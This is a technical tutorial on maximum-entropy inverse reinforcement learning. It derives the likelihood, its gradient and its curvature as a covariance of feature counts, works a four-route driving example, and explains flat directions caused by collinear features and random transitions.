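# Flat likelihood directions in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with nearly collinear features

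## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a linear reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of an agent's behaviour and searches for a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, that would account for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses ranging from helicopter control to predicting taxi routes. Copying the behaviour would be simpler, but one reason to learn a reward is that it can carry over to places the demonstrations never reached. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot has learned to prefer high speed limits and few stop signs, it can choose a turn at a junction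 the expert never visited, where having only copied the expert's turns would give it nothing to go on.

Maximum-entropy IRL treats the reward as a weighted sum of measured features and estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. When some features rise and fall together, as distance and travel time do on most journeys, very different weightings can fit the demonstrations almost equally well. The likelihood is then nearly flat along certain directions in the space of weights.

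### Trajectories, feature counts and reward weights

Most work on IRL models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken. In a road network, the states can be road segments, the actions turns at junctions, and the trajectories routes. Transitions there are deterministic, because a left turn from a given road always leads to the same next road. The formulas below assume deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, since random transitions change the likelihood.

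Each state, or each pair of state and action, has a list of numerical features. Adding up a feature's values along one trajectory gives its feature count, and f stands for the vector of all the counts. The reward of the trajectory is

θ·f = θ1f1 + θ2f2 + … + θkfk,

where θ is the vector of reward weights. The feature expectation of a policy is the average of f over the trajectories that the policy produces. Usage varies: Arora and Doshi write "expected feature count" for this average, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write "feature return" for the count along a single trajectory.

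Demonstrations alone do not determine the weights. If every weight is zero, all trajectories earn the same reward, so any behaviour is optimal and every data set is consistent with the all-zero reward. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change which trajectory is best. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state that it loses on leaving. They also describe a more troublesome case, in which two rewards have different optimal actions, but only in states that no demonstration visits.

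With a linear reward, the expected reward of a policy is θ·E[f], so two policies with the same feature expectation earn the same expected reward under any weights, including the agent's true ones. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the weight vector has length at most 1, the gap in expected reward is no larger than the distance between the two feature expectations. A learner can therefore do as well as the demonstrator by matching feature expectations, even if it never finds the demonstrator's weights. But different policies can have the same feature expectation. For example, a driver who alternates between a long route and a short one can have the same feature expectation as a driver who always takes one of intermediate length.

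### The path distribution

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) removed this second ambiguity in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over trajectories have a feature expectation equal to the demonstrated average, f̃. The principle selects the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), where the sum is over all possible trajectories τ. This distribution is the closest to uniform that still matches the features, so it gives some trajectories more probability than others only as far as the matching requires.

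The form of the distribution follows in a few lines. Attach a multiplier θj to the matching condition for each feature j, and one more multiplier, c, to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + c = 0.

So log P(τ) equals θ·f(τ) plus a constant, and the multipliers turn out to play the part of reward weights. Fixing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives the model:

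P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′.

The denominator Z(θ) is called the partition function. The "learned policy" is the random behaviour the model predicts at the current weights.

Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the first property with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road segment. A model that chooses an action at each junction based on the value of the best continuation gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

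The model also removes some of the ambiguity in the weights. With all weights at zero, it now predicts that every trajectory is equally likely, which demonstrations can contradict. Doubling the weights now changes the predictions too, because it doubles the log-odds between any two trajectories and so makes the predicted behaviour less random. A change of weights leaves every trajectory's probability unchanged only if it adds the same amount to the reward of every trajectory, in which case the extra factor cancels between the numerator and Z(θ).

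Ziebart and colleagues built the model to predict taxi drivers' routes from features of the roads. A real road network has far too many routes to list, so they compute the learned policy's feature expectation with two passes over the network. The backward pass starts at the end points and computes, for each action, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all continuations that begin with it. Dividing this sum by the total for the state gives the action's probability. The forward pass follows these probabilities from the starting state to compute how often the policy visits each state. The feature expectation is the sum of the states' features, weighted by these visit frequencies.

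### The likelihood and its gradient

Suppose there are m demonstrations, τ1 to τm, with average feature count f̃. The average log-likelihood per demonstration is

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ log P(τi | θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same average with its sign reversed, as a loss to minimise. Some other papers sum over the demonstrations without dividing by m, which gives the same best weights but makes every slope m times as steep. In either form the demonstrations enter only through f̃, so two different sets of routes with the same average counts lead to the same estimate.

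The first term, θ·f̃, has gradient f̃. For the second, differentiate log Z(θ) with respect to one weight:

∂ log Z / ∂θj = (1/Z) Σ fj(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) = Σ P(τ | θ) fj(τ).

The right-hand side is the average count of feature j under the learned policy. Putting the two terms together,

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Eθ[f],

the demonstrated feature expectation minus the predicted one. If the demonstrated routes are longer on average than the model predicts, the slope with respect to the distance weight is positive, and a step uphill raises that weight and makes long routes more probable. The climb ends where the gradient is zero, and there the two feature expectations agree. Maximum likelihood thus arrives at the matching condition from which the maximum-entropy argument set out. Since log Z(θ) is a convex function, L is concave: it has no minor summits on which a climber could get stuck.

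### Ridges, eigenvalues and the condition number

Even a hill with no minor summits can be a long, narrow ridge. With two weights, let θ1 be the distance east on a map, θ2 the distance north, and L the height of the ground. If the ridge runs from north-west to south-east, a few steps across it lower the height a lot, but the same few steps along the crest hardly change it.

Near the summit θ̂ the height is approximately a quadratic function of the step d away from it:

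L(θ̂ + d) ≈ L(θ̂) − ½ dᵀHd.

Here H, the curvature matrix, is the negative of the matrix of second derivatives of L. An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H scales without turning, so Hv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, we can choose as many mutually perpendicular eigenvectors as there are weights. In the picture, they point along the crest and straight across it. A step of length s along an eigenvector lowers the height by about ½λs², so the height falls less when the eigenvalue is small.

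Let H have rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). Its eigenvalues are therefore 9, for raising both weights equally, and 1, for raising one while lowering the other by the same amount. Varying either weight while the other stays fixed gives a curvature of 5, so neither weight looks badly determined, and this test misses the direction in which the curvature is only 1.

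The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is 9 here. In any given direction, the drop in height is proportional to the square of the distance from the peak, so a walker has to go √9 = 3 times as far along the crest as across it to descend by the same amount. The contour lines are therefore ellipses three times as long as they are wide. With a condition number of 10,000, they would be a hundred times as long as they are wide. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the condition number is infinite and the crest is level, to this approximation.

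### The four-route example

A small example makes all of this calculable by hand. A driver goes from home to work and makes two choices on the way. The first is between a short way round and a long one. The second is between a fast road and a slow but slightly more direct street. Let u be +1 for the long way and −1 for the short way, and let v be +1 for the fast road and −1 for the street. The two features are distance and travel time, each in a suitable unit and each as a deviation from the average of the four routes:

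f1 = u + εv (distance), f2 = u − εv (time), with ε = 0.1.

| Route | u | v | f1 (distance) | f2 (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way, fast road | +1 | +1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Long way, street | +1 | −1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Short way, fast road | −1 | +1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Short way, street | −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |

In the first choice, one option is both much longer and much slower than the other. In the second, one option is slightly shorter but slightly slower, and ε sets the size of these differences. Someone who dislikes both distance and delay has negative weights on distance and time.

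The reward of a route is

θ1f1 + θ2f2 = (θ1 + θ2)u + ε(θ1 − θ2)v.

Its exponential is a product of one factor that contains only u and another that contains only v. In the learned policy the two choices are therefore independent, and each is a biased coin. The coin for u comes up +1 with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ), where a = θ1 + θ2, and its average is (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ)/(eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ). That expression is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh a, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. The same calculation for v gives the second formula:

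E[u] = tanh(θ1 + θ2), E[v] = tanh(ε(θ1 − θ2)).

Write ū and v̄ for the averages of u and v over the demonstrations. Matching the averages of f1 and f2 is the same as matching ū and v̄, because u is half the sum of the two features and v is their difference divided by 2ε. Inverting the hyperbolic tangents then gives the maximum-likelihood weights:

θ1 + θ2 = artanh(ū), θ1 − θ2 = artanh(v̄)/ε,

where artanh(y) = ½ ln((1 + y)/(1 − y)). Half the sum of the two right-hand sides is θ1, and half their difference is θ2.

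Suppose that 100 demonstrations include 80 by the short way, and that 52 of the 100 use the fast road. Then ū = −0.6 and v̄ = 0.04, and the average feature counts are −0.596 for distance and −0.604 for time. At θ = 0 the model treats the four routes as equally likely and predicts zero for both averages, so the gradient there is simply (−0.596, −0.604). At the maximum,

θ1 + θ2 = artanh(−0.6) = −0.693 and θ1 − θ2 = artanh(0.04)/0.1 = 0.400,

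which gives θ1 = −0.146 and θ2 = −0.547. Read as preferences, these weights describe a driver who minds a unit of extra time almost four times as much as a unit of extra distance.

With these weights the model assigns the short way with the fast road a probability of 0.8 × 0.52 = 41.6%, and the short way with the street 38.4%. The long way gets 10.4% with the fast road and 9.6% with the street. The proportions in the demonstrations can differ from these. For example, 40, 40, 12 and 8 trips on the four routes, in that order, give the same ū and v̄ and therefore the same weights. The fit reproduces the two averages but does not capture any further pattern in the data, such as drivers preferring the fast road mainly when they go the long way.

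For the fitted weights to be finite, the trips must also vary. If all 100 trips had gone the short way, ū would be −1, where artanh has no finite value. The likelihood would keep rising as θ1 + θ2 fell, so it would have no maximum. Similarly, θ1 − θ2 has no finite estimate if the choice between the fast road and the street is the same on every trip.

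## Why the curvature is a covariance of feature counts

The gradient of the likelihood is the demonstrated feature expectation f̃ minus the predicted one, and the curvature measures how fast that gradient changes with the weights. Because f̃ does not depend on the weights, the curvature depends only on how much a small change in the weights changes the predicted expectation.

### Differentiating log Z a second time

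The average log-likelihood is L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). Its first term is linear in the weights, so it vanishes when we differentiate twice. What remains is

Hjk = −∂²L/∂θj∂θk = ∂² log Z/∂θj∂θk = ∂Eθ[fj]/∂θk.

The last step uses the earlier result that the first derivative of log Z with respect to θj is the predicted average of feature j. We now have to differentiate that average, Eθ[fj] = Σ P(τ | θ) fj(τ), with respect to another weight, θk. The counts fj(τ) are fixed properties of the trajectories, so θk enters only through the probabilities. Since log P(τ | θ) = θ·f(τ) − log Z(θ),

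∂ log P(τ | θ)/∂θk = fk(τ) − Eθ[fk].

The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

∂P(τ | θ)/∂θk = P(τ | θ) (fk(τ) − Eθ[fk]).

So a small increase in weight k makes a trajectory more probable if it has more of feature k than the average trajectory, and less probable if it has less. Multiplying by fj(τ) and summing over all trajectories,

∂Eθ[fj]/∂θk = Σ P(τ | θ) fj(τ) (fk(τ) − Eθ[fk]) = Eθ[fj fk] − Eθ[fj] Eθ[fk].

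The right-hand side is the covariance of the two feature counts: the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive when the counts tend to rise and fall together, and when j = k it is the variance of a single count. Collecting the results for every pair of features into one matrix,

H(θ) = Covθ(f).

The Hessian of L itself is −Covθ(f), because a hill curves downwards.

We can check this on the four routes. At θ = 0 the model predicts an average of zero for both distance and time. If the distance weight rises to 0.1 and the time weight stays at zero, the formulas for the two choices give E[u] = tanh(0.1) = 0.0997 and E[v] = tanh(0.01) = 0.0100, so the predicted average distance rises to 0.1007 and the predicted average time to 0.0987. At θ = 0 the variance of distance is 1 + ε² = 1.01 and its covariance with time is 1 − ε² = 0.99. Multiplying each by 0.1 predicts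 rises of 0.101 and 0.099, which match the actual rises up to a small linear approximation error. Predicted time rises almost as much as predicted distance because a driver with a slight taste for distance takes the long way more often, and the long way is also slow. Changing either weight therefore has nearly the same effect on the gradient, which makes the two weights hard to tell apart.

### Curvature along a direction

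Let v be a direction in weight space with length 1. The curvature along it is vᵀHv, and writing out the sum gives

vᵀHv = Σ vj vk Covθ(fj, fk) = Varθ(v·f).

For each trajectory, v·f is the sum of its feature counts weighted by v. The curvature along v is the variance of this sum under the learned policy. Each eigenvalue of H is therefore the variance of v·f when v is the corresponding eigenvector. Since a variance is never negative, L cannot curve upwards in any direction, so L is concave.

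Curvature requires a feature count to vary across routes, not just to be large. If every route crosses 50 junctions, the junction count has zero variance and its weight has no effect on the predictions. Two features can also each vary a lot while some combination of them barely varies. For example, the variance of their difference is Var(f1) + Var(f2) − 2 Cov(f1, f2), and a large covariance can cancel most of the other two terms. The diagonal of H does not show this because it contains only the individual variances, not the covariance.

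The formula for H does not contain the demonstrations, so they affect the curvature only by determining the estimate θ̂ at which we evaluate it. Two data sets that lead to the same θ̂ have the same curvature there. At a fixed θ, the curvature of the summed log-likelihood grows in proportion to the total number of demonstrations, but the curvature of the average log-likelihood stays the same.

H is the covariance of the feature counts under the fitted model, which generally differs from their covariance in the demonstrations. Maximum likelihood matches the model's average counts to the data, but not necessarily their variances and covariances. In the data set of 40, 40, 12 and 8 trips, for example, u and v have a covariance of 0.064, but in the fitted model it is zero. As a result, the variance of distance is 0.663 in the data and 0.650 in the model, and the variance of time is 0.637 in the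 data and 0.650 in the model. The difference is small here, but a model that describes the behaviour badly can have a curvature far from the observed covariance.

### The curvature matrix of the four routes

With f1 = u + εv and f2 = u − εv, and with u and v independent in the learned policy, the variances add:

Var(f1) = Var(f2) = Var(u) + ε² Var(v), Cov(f1, f2) = Var(u) − ε² Var(v).

As for the earlier matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding the off-diagonal entry to the diagonal one gives the eigenvalue for (1, 1), and subtracting it gives the eigenvalue for (1, −1):

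2 Var(u) for (1, 1), 2ε² Var(v) for (1, −1).

A variable that takes the values +1 and −1 with average y has variance 1 − y². At θ = 0 the two options in each choice are equally likely, so both variances are 1, and H has rows (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the condition number is 100. The contour lines of the likelihood are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide.

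The direction (1, −1) corresponds to the difference between distance and time, f1 − f2 = 2εv. The large variable u cancels, leaving only the choice between the fast road and the street, multiplied by 0.2. Drivers make that choice as unpredictably as the other one, but it affects the feature counts so little that even a sizeable change in θ1 − θ2 barely alters their behaviour.

At the fitted weights, where ū = −0.6 and v̄ = 0.04, the variances are 0.64 for u and 0.9984 for v. The eigenvalues are then 1.28 and 0.01997, and the condition number falls to about 64. It falls because drivers choose more predictably between the long and the short way, which lowers the curvature in the steep direction without raising it in the flat direction.

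| Weights | Var(u) | Var(v) | Eigenvalue for (1, 1) | Eigenvalue for (1, −1) | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Fitted weights | 0.64 | 0.9984 | 1.28 | 0.01997 | 64 |

### Fisher information

The same matrix measures how much information a single demonstration provides about the weights. For one trajectory τ, the gradient of log P(τ | θ), called the score, is f(τ) − Eθ[f]. If the trajectories come from the model with weights θ, the score has mean zero, and its covariance is by definition the Fisher information. Subtracting the constant Eθ[f] does not change the covariance, so the Fisher information is Covθ(f), which is H.

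The second derivative of log P(τ | θ) is the same for every τ, so the curvature equals the Fisher information for any data set and at any weights. In many other statistical models, the curvature depends on the data, and only its average equals the Fisher information. The Fisher information from m independent demonstrations is mH.

For the four routes at θ = 0, the score along the unit vector in the direction (1, 1) is +1.41 or −1.41, depending on whether the driver went the long way or the short way. Along (1, −1) it is +0.14 or −0.14. Squaring these gives the two eigenvalues, 2 and 0.02. One trip therefore gives as much information about the sum of the weights as 100 trips give about their difference.

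### How far apart two nearby policies are

A flat direction is a change of weights that alters the learned policy very little. To put a number on "very little", we can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the policies at weights θ and θ + Δ it is

D(θ ‖ θ + Δ) = Σ P(τ | θ) log [P(τ | θ) / P(τ | θ + Δ)].

This is the average amount of log-probability that a forecaster loses per trajectory by using the weights θ + Δ when the behaviour comes from θ. It is zero only if the two policies give every trajectory the same probability. Substituting the exponential form of the model,

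D(θ ‖ θ + Δ) = log Z(θ + Δ) − log Z(θ) − Δ·Eθ[f].

Since Eθ[f] is the gradient of log Z at θ, the right-hand side is the gap between log Z and its tangent plane. To second order, that gap depends only on the curvature:

D(θ ‖ θ + Δ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

At the maximum θ̂, the demonstrated and predicted feature averages are equal, so we can replace Eθ̂[f] with f̃, and the expression for the divergence becomes L(θ̂) − L(θ̂ + Δ). The drop in average log-likelihood from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ therefore exactly equals the divergence between the two policies, however large Δ is. Weights along a nearly flat direction fit the data almost equally well because they predict almost the same behaviour.

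In the example, the fitted weights are −0.146 for distance and −0.547 for time. Moving to equal weights of −0.347 takes a step of about (−0.2, +0.2), for which the quadratic formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.01997 × 0.08 = 0.0008. Over all 100 trips this adds up to 0.08, so the data are only about 1.08 times as probable under the fitted weights as under the equal weights. A step of the same length in the steep direction, (−0.2, −0.2), has an exact divergence of 0.043, so over 100 trips the data are about 76 times as probable under the fitted weights as under the shifted ones. The quadratic formula overestimates this divergence at 0.051 because the curvature falls along the step as drivers settle on the short route.

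Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound this kind of error. The third derivative of log Z is an average product of three deviations, which is at most the largest possible deviation times a variance. So the curvature in any direction changes by a factor of at most e^S over a step Δ, where S is the length of Δ times the greatest possible distance between a trajectory's counts and the predicted average. If S is at most 1, the divergence is between 0.37 and 0.72 times ΔᵀHΔ (the ideal multiple is one half). In the example, no route's counts can be more than 2.84 from the average, so these bounds hold for every step shorter than 0.35, including both steps above, which have length 0.28.

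### Random transitions split the covariance

So far we have assumed that an action in a given state always has the same result. When results are random, the feature counts vary with both the agent's choices and the environment's randomness, but only the variation from the agent's choices produces curvature.

The model itself has to change as well. The entropy of a distribution over trajectories includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results, whether or not the agent has any liking for them. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend causal entropy for random environments. It adds up, over the time steps, only the entropy of the agent's action given the current state. Maximising causal entropy subject to the matching of feature expectations leads to a policy that we can compute backwards from the end:

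π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

Here φ(s, a) is the list of feature values for taking action a in state s, the sum in V(s) runs over the available actions, and the average E[V(s′)] is over the possible next states. V(s) acts as a softened maximum of the values of the actions. With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, V at the starting state equals log Z, and the whole model reduces to the path distribution used above. In the random case V at the start takes over the role of log Z, so the objective becomes

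L(θ) = θ·f̃ − V(θ),

where V(θ) is the value at the start, averaged over starting states if there are several. Its gradient is still f̃ − Eθ[f]. Its second derivative is no longer −Covθ(f), and a running forecast shows why.

Imagine an observer who follows one trajectory and at each moment knows the average final feature count that the policy would reach from there. The forecast starts at Eθ[f] and ends at the actual count f(τ). In between, it changes on two kinds of occasion. When the agent picks an action, the forecast shifts by the difference between the expected count after that action and the expected count before the agent chose. When the environment then produces the next state, the forecast shifts again, by the difference between what the new state promises and what the action promised on average. Let A be the sum of all the shifts due to actions and C the sum of all the shifts due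 to chance. Then

f(τ) − Eθ[f] = A + C.

Each shift averages zero given everything that happened before it. Hence the product of an earlier shift and a later one also averages zero, A and C are uncorrelated, and their covariances add:

Covθ(f) = Cov(A) + Cov(C).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this split for general state and action spaces. Cov(A) is the action covariance and Cov(C) the dynamics covariance.

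To see which part gives the curvature, differentiate the probability of a trajectory again. It is now a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities do not contain θ. Differentiating the backward recursion shows that the derivative of log π(a | s) with respect to θ is exactly the shift in the forecast that action a causes. Adding over the trajectory, the derivative of log P(τ | θ) is A, where in the deterministic case it was the full deviation f(τ) − Eθ[f]. So

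∂Eθ[fj]/∂θk = Eθ[fj Ak] = Eθ[(Eθ[fj] + Aj + Cj) Ak] = Eθ[Aj Ak].

The constant Eθ[fj] drops out because Ak averages zero, and Cj drops out because it is uncorrelated with Ak. The curvature matrix is therefore the action covariance:

H(θ) = Cov(A) = Covθ(f) − Cov(C).

H is also still the Fisher information, since A is the score, and ½ΔᵀHΔ still approximates the divergence between nearby policies. These formulas are for temperature β = 1, where β is the number that multiplies the entropy in some versions of the model. In general, the curvature of this objective is the action covariance divided by β, which equals β times the Fisher information.

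A feature's variance can be split into a part due to the choice of action and a part due to chance. Suppose that a driver runs into a traffic jam with probability 0.8 on the fast road and 0.2 on the street, and let a feature be +1 for a jam and −1 for none. Its expected value is +0.6 on the fast road and −0.6 on the street. If the driver takes each half the time, the feature has variance 1. The choice of road moves the expected value 0.6 above or below its overall mean of 0, so the action part of the variance is 0.6² = 0.36, and the other 0.64 comes from chance. If the feature has weight θ and all other weights are zero, its average is 0.6 tanh(0.6θ), and the slope of this average at θ = 0 is 0.36, equal to the action part.

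A random starting state also counts as part of the dynamics, since the agent does not choose it. Suppose that turns on a road network are perfectly reliable, but half of the drivers live farther out, which adds 10 units of distance and 10 units of time to each of their routes. The difference between the two groups adds 25 to the variance of distance and 25 to the variance of time, but it adds nothing to the curvature, because the extra units apply to every route a given driver can choose. When trips have different starting points and destinations, as in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi data, the curvature is the covariance of feature counts among the routes available for each trip, averaged over trips. Pooling the counts from all trips can therefore make the data seem far more informative about the weights than they are.

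### A coin that the agent cannot influence

In the extreme case, a feature depends only on chance. Suppose the four-route example has a third feature, set by a fair coin toss after the driver arrives at work, that is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Its variance is 1, but the choice of route doesn't change the forecast of the toss, so the action part and the curvature are both 0.

The weight θ3 on the coin adds ½θ3 − ½θ3 = 0 to the value of every route. The objective is therefore

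L(θ) = θ1f̃1 + θ2f̃2 − log Z(θ1, θ2) + θ3c̄,

where c̄ is the average of the coin feature in the demonstrations. If 54 of the 100 tosses came up heads, c̄ = 0.08. The likelihood surface then slopes upwards along θ3 with the constant gradient 0.08 and never turns down, so the estimate runs off to plus infinity. With 46 heads it would run off to minus infinity. Only an exact tie stops it, and 100 fair tosses end in a tie about 8% of the time.

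The weight grows without limit because the matching condition cannot be met. The condition requires a policy under which the coin averages 0.08, but the coin averages zero under every policy. The weight is the multiplier that enforces the condition, and no value is large enough to enforce it. Zero curvature alone would have left the weight undetermined, but combined with the chance surplus in the data, it pushes the weight to infinity.

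An alternative objective is the likelihood of the agent's actions alone, the average over demonstrations of Σ log π(a | s). This likelihood ignores the coin's weight, which does not affect any action probability here. It equals the feature-matching objective minus the coin's observed contribution, θ3c̄. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two objectives differ by the average, over the transitions in the demonstrations, of the difference between V at the next state and its expected value. That difference averages zero under the true transition probabilities, so the objectives agree in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, and they agree on any data set if the transitions are deterministic. However, the policy likelihood may not be concave when transitions are random. Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,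 assert that it is concave and place no restriction on the transitions, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step environment in which the likelihood is lower at the midpoint between two weight vectors than at either of them.

When starting states are random, the learner can easily remove the resulting chance surplus by averaging V over the starting states in the demonstrations, in their observed proportions. The objective stays concave, and if transitions are deterministic, it equals the policy likelihood. The effect of chance later in the trajectory is harder to remove. In a footnote to their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues suggest first fitting the model to the raw feature averages, then running the resulting policy in the environment to get better estimates of those averages. In the coin example, enough runs would bring the coin's average back to about zero.

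### The 2008 approximation and the agent's luck

The 2008 paper does not use causal entropy. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues propose an approximation that keeps the exponential form and multiplies it by the probabilities of the transitions:

P(τ | θ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) × (product of the transition probabilities along τ) / Z(θ).

They justify it by assuming that random transitions have only a limited effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the formula as an exact model. They derive it as the distribution over trajectories that, among all those matching the demonstrated feature averages, diverges least from a reference distribution in which a trajectory's probability depends only on its transition probabilities.

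Taken literally like this, the model can match the coin. It makes heads e²ᶿ times as probable as tails, where θ is the coin's weight, so the predicted average is tanh θ. Matching an average of 0.08 gives a finite weight of artanh(0.08) = 0.080. The original covariance identity holds in full because the weights now affect the probability of every event in a trajectory. The curvature at the estimate is 1 − 0.08² = 0.994. This apparently well-determined preference for heads comes from treating a fair coin as biased in the driver's favour, and each further toss appears to add information about what the driver wants.

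The error in the reported weights can carry over to the predicted choices. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a sure two-step path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads straight to the goal half of the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. In the literal model, a probability of one half lowers the lucky outcome's score by only log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the unlucky outcome adds almost nothing to the sum because of its penalty. If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut, even though the sure path always has the higher expected reward.

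In the algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published, the backward pass follows the literal formula and averages exponentiated rewards over the possible next states, but the forward pass uses the true transition probabilities. The coin therefore stays fair, the predicted average stays at zero, and the gradient for the coin's weight stays at 0.08. Plain gradient ascent with these steps would increase the weight without bound, although the literal formula has a finite solution.

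Snoswell and colleagues prove a result that covers a many-sided version of the coin. Suppose every state is equally likely to be the first one, and equally likely to come next whatever the agent does. The forward pass of the 2008 algorithm then visits all states equally often, but the literal model requires more visits to states with higher rewards. The algorithm therefore computes the wrong feature expectations for the literal model whenever the states' rewards differ. Ziebart confirmed to them that the published algorithms are approximate. However, the literal model is wrong about what an agent can achieve in such an environment, where equal visits are correct.

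The mixture of the two passes also has no curvature matrix in the usual sense. Suppose an agent can play safe or gamble. The first feature is 1 if it gambles and 0 if it does not. The second is +1 or −1 with equal chances after a gamble and 0 otherwise. Raising a positive weight on the second feature makes gambling look more attractive in the backward pass, which raises the predicted average of the first feature. Raising the weight on the first feature also makes gambling more common, but the forward pass keeps the average of the second at zero. For the gradient of any smooth function, these two effects would have to be equal, because the order of differentiation does not matter. The algorithm's steps therefore do not follow the gradient of any fixed function when transitions are random. When transitions are deterministic, the two passes are consistent and the covariance identity applies.

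Snoswell and colleagues replaced the forward pass with an exact calculation of the literal model's feature expectations and tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent's moves have random results. They defined the loss as how much worse the best policy for the learned reward performed under the true reward, summed over the states. With 50 demonstrations, the average loss was 55 for the exact algorithm and 634 for the 2008 algorithm. All the algorithms started from the 2008 formula, so the gap shows the benefit of consistent gradients but not how the causal model would have performed. Even with many more demonstrations, the exact algorithm's loss did not fall to zero. They traced this to the demonstrations, in which an optimal agent reached the goal in only about 82% of the episodes. When they kept only the successful episodes, the loss fell to zero. This is what we would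 expect from a model in which bad luck counts as evidence of what the agent wanted, since discarding the failures removes accidents that would otherwise affect the learned reward.

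## Exact collinearity, near-collinearity and low variance

The curvature along a direction v is the variance of v·f, a weighted sum of feature counts, under the learned policy. With random transitions, it is only the part of that variance that comes from the agent's choices. A direction is therefore flat when this variance is small, which can happen for several reasons. The sum may be the same on every trajectory, two varying features may almost cancel, a single feature may hardly differ between the available routes, or the agent may be so predictable that nothing varies much. A variance can also look small only because the feature is measured in a large unit. These cases cannot be distinguished by the size of an eigenvalue, and recording more trajectories helps with some of them but not others.

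### Sums that are the same on every trajectory

Suppose we give the four routes a third feature, fuel, which always equals distance plus time, so f3 = f1 + f2. Raising the weights on distance and time by t and lowering the weight on fuel by t then adds t(f1 + f2 − f3) = 0 to the reward of every route. With t = 0.5, the fitted weights of −0.146 for distance, −0.547 for time and zero for fuel become 0.354, −0.047 and −0.5, which predict exactly the same behaviour. The first set describes a driver who dislikes distance, while the second describes one who likes distance but hates burning fuel. We cannot tell the two apart from any number of trips on these roads, because (1, 1, −1) is a null direction.

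Null directions are the same at all weights. The exponential form gives every available trajectory a positive probability at any finite weights, so a sum has zero variance only if it has the same value on all of them. This condition does not depend on θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the corresponding result for random transitions. A learner can therefore find the null directions before seeing any demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) computes them at θ = 0, where the agent acts uniformly at random. It then removes the corresponding part of the demonstrated feature averages, so that sampling noise cannot move the weights along a null direction, as it did with the fair coin.

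Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, calls a null direction a direction of constancy and proves that the log-likelihood along a line is either constant everywhere or strictly concave everywhere. If there are several maxima, they differ only by null directions and all give the same probability distribution, so Geyer regards the ambiguity as a computational nuisance at worst. That is right for predicting routes on the same roads, but too optimistic for using the weights in a hilly city, where fuel no longer equals distance plus time.

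Regression programs often handle exact collinearity by dropping a feature. Dropping fuel sets its weight to zero, but infinitely many other weights fit the data equally well, so the zero is not evidence about whether drivers care about fuel.

### Progress towards the goal

An exact dependence may not be visible in the features of single steps. For example, a feature might measure how many kilometres closer to work each step brings the driver. If home is 10 km from work, one route might make progress of 4, 3 and 3 km in its three steps, and another might make 6, then −1 on a detour around a river, then 5. The feature's values differ between steps and between routes, but they add up to 10 on every route from home to work. The feature's count therefore has no variance, and its weight has no effect on the predictions.

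The same thing happens with any function ψ of the state if each step from s to s′ contributes ψ(s) − ψ(s′). The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum over the trajectory is ψ(start) − ψ(end). This is potential shaping, and ψ is the potential. In this case, ψ is the remaining distance to work.

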